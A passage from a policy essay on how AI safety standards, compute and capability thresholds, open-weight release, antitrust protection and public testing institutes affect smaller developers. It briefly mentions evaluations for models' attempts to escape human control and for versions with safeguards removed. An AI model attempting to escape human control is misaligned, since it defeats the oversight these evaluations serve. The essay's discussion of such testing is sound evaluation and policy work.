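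National authorities can act faster. In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp, about a month after extending an investigation to those terms.

A developer can **sue in a national court**, which can suspend a clause, declare it void and award damages. An urgent order may take only weeks, as it did in the crane case, but the developer has to pay its own lawyers and, in many countries, part of the labs' costs if it loses. Under EU rules on damages claims, a developer with a plausible case can ask the court to order the labs to disclose specific categories of documents. The developer then has to prove how much money the clause cost it, which can take years. The rules presume that cartels cause harm, and they define cartels to include joint action against competitors. The presumption might therefore cover the hosting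 ban, but probably not the audit clause.

A developer can combine these routes. If it had a year of cash left, it might ask a national court to suspend the hosting ban, since the written clause would be most of the evidence it needed. It could complain about the revocation clause to the Commission, which is better equipped to assess market effects and evidence of danger. If the Commission later found an infringement, national courts could not contradict that finding, so the developer would have to prove only its losses.

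The developer should start collecting evidence before it chooses a route. It should ask in writing to join the body and see the tests, offer an equivalent audit, and keep every refusal. It also needs the evidence that EMC lacked, such as emails from customers who rejected its model because it had no certificate, and monthly sales figures from before and after the standard took effect.

The speed of a ruling may matter more than its outcome, because an open-weight model can lose much of its value within months. Ribera said in a September 2026 speech that traditional enforcement could sometimes come late in digital markets. The European Commission is revising the regulations that govern its antitrust procedures, partly to keep up with the digital economy.

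## Can safety standards be designed to exclude fewer developers?

The people who write a safety standard can avoid excluding developers unnecessarily by applying it to fewer developers, accepting more than one way to meet it, paying for the tests, or sharing control of it. Developers would then need to turn to competition law less often, but most of these choices reduce safety somewhat.

### Thresholds based on revenue, compute and capability

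*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, recommends choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. Legislators should base the threshold on company size if they want to protect start-ups, or on how well the model performs in hacking tests if they want to prevent cyberattacks.

A revenue threshold is the most direct protection against compliance costs. But a small company can release a dangerous model, and the California experts cited DeepSeek when they advised against general thresholds based on the developer. *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up the AI race* (Olson, 2026) reported in October that Reflection was preparing a powerful open-weight model. The company's revenue may be low enough to exempt it from the state laws' main duties, even though it won't be able to recall the weights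 after release.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues for regulating companies rather than models, because any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. That makes sense for duties that concern a whole company, such as guarding its computers against thieves, but less sense for testing, where the danger depends on the model.

Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold because developers can estimate it before they start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) supports a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because only a few companies can train models at that scale, and only once or twice a year. The weakness is that developers can get the same abilities with less training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing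 model, for instance by distillation, can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. At the prices used earlier, a tenfold cut would lower the cost of training a model from $140m to $14m and put the model well below the state laws' threshold.

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per answer can replace about 99% of the training. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the same answer from the smaller model would cost $1 to $10. Few companies could sell a chatbot at that price, but a criminal looking for one serious software flaw would pay it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold counts the computing used this way.

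Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to allow for these savings when they calculate a model's compute. Their numbers are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. The correction would also bring more small developers under the rules. If regulators multiplied the compute of every distilled model by ten, a start-up's distilled model would reach the 10²⁶ threshold after $14m of spending.

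Compute thresholds also rely on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Splitting a training run across several sites would make checking harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a compute threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous.

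A capability threshold comes closest to measuring danger, and it treats harmless open and closed models alike. But a developer must pay to train and test its model before learning whether the rule covers it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch.

The test for which models a standard covers matters too. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier models as those within a year of the best on general benchmarks, but acknowledges that a specialised biology model might score badly on those benchmarks and still be dangerous. A relative definition also drops models as they age, even though a model that could help make a weapon last year still can.

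The California experts therefore suggest using compute, if at all, as a cheap first filter, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats it as a way to decide which models need a closer look. Suppose 40 models a year pass the compute filter, a short screening test costs €100,000, and a full evaluation costs €5m. If only four models need the full evaluation, the total cost is

40 × €0.1m + 4 × €5m = €24m,

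compared with €200m for evaluating all 40 in full. The other 36 developers pay €100,000 each. What this gives up in safety is the dangerous models that either stage misses. The EU has a partial remedy, because a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model below the compute threshold.

### Requiring results and accepting an equivalent route

Thresholds don't help an open-weight developer above them if the standard requires something that developer cannot do. A standard can instead specify a result and let developers choose how to reach it. For example, it could require that a model give no substantial new help with biological weapons, even after an attacker has modified it, without specifying how the developer must release the model.

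American safety law for children's products works this way. The California experts cite its lead limit of 100 parts per million. Toymakers can choose their own materials, but they have to prove that they meet the limit. In 2011 Congress relaxed some of the outside testing requirements for very small manufacturers but kept the limits. Specifying results can therefore remove a ban on a way of doing business, but someone still has to pay to prove compliance.

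*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, is the most complete published example of what an equivalent route for open weights might involve. It describes how the company tested its models Inkling and Inkling-Small before publishing the weights. The company first ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge, general misuse and harmful images or audio. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling for different dangers, including help with weapons and attempts to escape human control. Finally, the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested those versions. They gave no new help with weapons or hacking compared with existing open models, so the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

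Thinking Machines chose the outside testers and made the final decision itself, so this is evidence that a smaller developer can do the work, but it doesn't show that the developer's judgement was correct. Comparing each new model with existing open ones also allows the risk to grow a little with each release.

Thinking Machines proposes releasing more capable models in stages. Selected defenders would first use the model through an API. Vetted users could then fine-tune it on the company's servers, and the company would release the weights only if the evidence supported doing so. Anthropic took a similar first step with Claude Mythos Preview, giving a small group of trusted organisations early access so they could prepare defences. Thinking Machines already sells hosted fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning stage suits its business. A developer without such a service would have to build one or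 pay a hosting company. Thinking Machines also says it has not worked out what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could replace some of the controls that an open-weight developer loses at release. The company thinks this is promising in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model has to learn from its training data. But a capable model might infer what the developer removed.

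None of these measures can correct a mistake after the weights are public, so an equivalent route has to catch more dangers before release. Suppose ordinary tests catch 90% of dangerous models, and a closed lab can prevent half the harm from the rest by withdrawing them. An open-weight developer would then need tests that catch 95% to match that protection, assuming the missed models are equally harmful. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a tiered version of this idea, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. Nobody can yet measure the accuracy of tests well enough to know whether two routes are equally safe, so whoever judges equivalence would have a lot of discretion.

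The simplest alternative is to exempt open weights. The White House's unpublished testing framework apparently does so, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. An exemption removes the obstacle for open-weight developers, but it also lets them skip testing before the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the government's risk review should cover open models. It considers the common objection that testing them is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus, and it answered. That is a good reason to test models with their safeguards removed, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines have done, though the answer doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

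### Trading antitrust protection for open weights

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposed making antitrust protection for AI labs conditional on releasing open models. The leading labs want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust liability so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft and distillation of their models. A lab that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

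The three argue that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them and choose Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. If the labs could work together against distillation, they would fear publishing these models less. Any company with servers could then offer the published models, and competition would push the price towards the cost of computing.

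Only labs that accepted the protection would have to publish. This is less intrusive than a general duty to open models, but a lab would accept only if the protection were worth more to it than the sales it would lose by publishing. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. If Congress passed such a bill without conditions, labs would have little reason to publish in exchange for protection.

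The schedule would determine how much competition the published models created. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so few developers would switch to American models that labs published a year late. Publishing after five months would give American buyers a better model than Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind, but the labs would lose more sales.

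In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) object to the labs' side of the trade, calling the labs' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption for cooperation against distillation would let the leading labs act jointly against a technique that some of their open-weight competitors use, so its drafters would have to define that cooperation narrowly.

Even if the trade worked as intended, it could hurt small open-weight developers while helping firms that use other companies' models. A start-up that builds a medical app would benefit from a free, capable American model. But Reflection and Mistral, which train open-weight models themselves, would face free competition from companies with far more computing power.

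Safety would depend on the independent evaluation. A schedule puts pressure on evaluators to finish in time, and a mistake would be permanent. A lab might also prefer to fail the evaluation, since it could then keep its model closed and perhaps keep its antitrust protection. Evaluators would need to know whether a failed model was really dangerous or the lab had made little effort to prepare a safer version.

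*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compulsory but more modest version. Large labs would have to publish small models trained similarly to their largest ones and distilled from them. Outsiders could use these for safety research, and the labs would give away less of what they sell. But outsiders could not use the small models to study abilities that only the large ones have. Neither idea has a track record yet, and a US safe harbour would not protect the labs from Article 101 in Europe.

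### Public and shared testing

If a government or the industry as a whole pays for tests, a small developer can meet a demanding standard without paying the full price. The US and UK governments already run testing institutes, though these institutes have mainly served the largest developers.

The American centre was called CAISI until the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It offers voluntary agreements to private developers and tests models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply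 versions with weaker safeguards or none, and open-weight releases most need this kind of testing. The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but testing a model after its release can only warn people.

Britain's AISI also tests models before release by agreement with their developers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it has over 100 technical staff and £66m a year, far more than the American centre. AISI has also published its testing software (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025). Any developer can use the software without an agreement, so it is the public help most clearly open to small firms, though they still need skilled staff to run the tests and interpret the results.

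Neither institute's agreements give a small developer a right to be tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that testing organisations choose their work partly by how risky a model is and how much they expect to learn from it. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it gives a start-up with a fairly harmless model low priority. If customers insisted on a certificate, that start-up would lose sales because its model was not risky enough to be tested sooner.

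The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require the American centre to test models before release and give it a deadline. If the centre missed the deadline, the developer could release its model anyway. This would protect small developers from a long wait, but if the centre were understaffed, untested models would be released. The Institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry while there are only about five frontier labs.

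Public testers may also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the American centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A small developer that had criticised the government might reasonably hesitate to hand over its unreleased model.

A levy on the industry could fund audits without taxpayer money. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists this as one of several alternatives to developers paying their own auditors, along with payment by insurers and a fund managed by a regulator. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65bn in August, so a 0.1% levy on Anthropic alone would raise $65m a year, enough for six audits at $10m each.

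The best evidence for separating auditors from the companies they audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published in 2013, the regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund contributed. A pollution reading is also far easier to recheck than a judgement about what an AI model might do.

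Shared funding for testing gives up little safety if the testers are competent, but it doesn't pay for the developer's own staff. Companies that pay most of a levy will also probably expect a say in how the testers spend it.

### Rules for standards bodies

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the most relevant proposal for sharing control of AI safety work. The proposal is a draft from the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose contributors included Nvidia, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect confidential reports of security incidents and turn them into advice. It is separate from SAFA, which the three leading labs are planning. No single company or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings, and the same procedures would apply to open and closed models. SAFE could also publish tests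 that any developer could reuse.

SAFE would share lessons rather than certify models, so it is only a partial guide to designing a body whose approval customers require. Most of its drafters also come from companies that benefit from open models. A neutral body would need rules that apply even when its founders disagree with the outcome.

A standards body could reserve board seats for small and open-weight developers, as FINRA does for small brokers. How much the seats would help depends on the voting rule. If a board has twelve members and decides by a two-thirds majority, eight votes pass a proposal, so these developers would need five seats to block one. With two seats, they could learn about plans early and object, but the other ten members could outvote them. Small developers should also have their own seats, because a seat for open-weight developers might go to a large company such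 as Meta.

If smaller and open-weight developers had enough votes to block an unfair test, they could also block a necessary one. Developers that cannot afford strict tests, or whose models would fail them, have a reason to vote for weak ones. Giving some seats to independent experts would help, because neither large developers nor smaller and open-weight ones could then decide alone.

Releasing everything about a test except the questions to members and outsiders on the same day would remove most of the members' head start. Auditors would still have to keep some methods private, as *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts.

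An excluded developer also needs an independent appeal, like the one the ship-classification societies agreed to in 2009. A panel could correct a wrong result within weeks, far sooner than a competition authority could. For an open-weight developer, the result should stand until the panel decides, because publishing the weights before then would make the appeal pointless. A closed lab could more safely release its model under supervision during an appeal.

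Expiry dates on rules affect small developers differently from expiry dates on certificates. If a rule lapses after two years unless the standards body renews it, its founders have to defend their early choices again after outsiders have had time to gather evidence. But if a dispute blocks renewal, a useful protection may disappear. The body could reduce this risk by keeping the rule in force for a few more months while it decides.

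*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that certificates remain valid only while the assumptions behind them hold. Frequent renewal would be expensive for a small developer. An open-weight model might need it less often than a closed one, because the published file never changes, while a closed lab may alter its model and filters every month. But attackers keep finding new ways to misuse the same file. Customers would learn of such a discovery through renewal, though renewal could not protect anyone from copies that attackers already had.

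### Comparing the design choices

| Design choice | Exclusion it reduces | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Compliance costs for small firms | Misses dangerous models from small firms |
| Compute threshold | Costs for developers of smaller models | Misses distilled models and those that compute longer per answer |
| Capability threshold | Restrictions on harmless models, open or closed | Misses dangers that the tests don't cover |
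| Compute filter, then short test | Most of the cost of full evaluations | Misses dangers that either stage overlooks |
| Equivalent route for open weights | Bans on open release | No correction after release |
| Full exemption for open weights | All barriers to open release | No check before an irreversible release |
| Antitrust protection in return for open weights | Lack of access for firms that build on models | More irreversible releases, on a schedule |
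| Public or levy-funded tests | Testing fees | Little, unless testers lack staff or independence |
| Reserved seats and appeals | Control by competitors | Slower decisions and possibly weaker tests |
| Published test procedures | Members' head start | Some developers prepare for the test alone |
| Expiry dates for rules | Lasting advantage from early choices | Gaps in protection if renewal fails |
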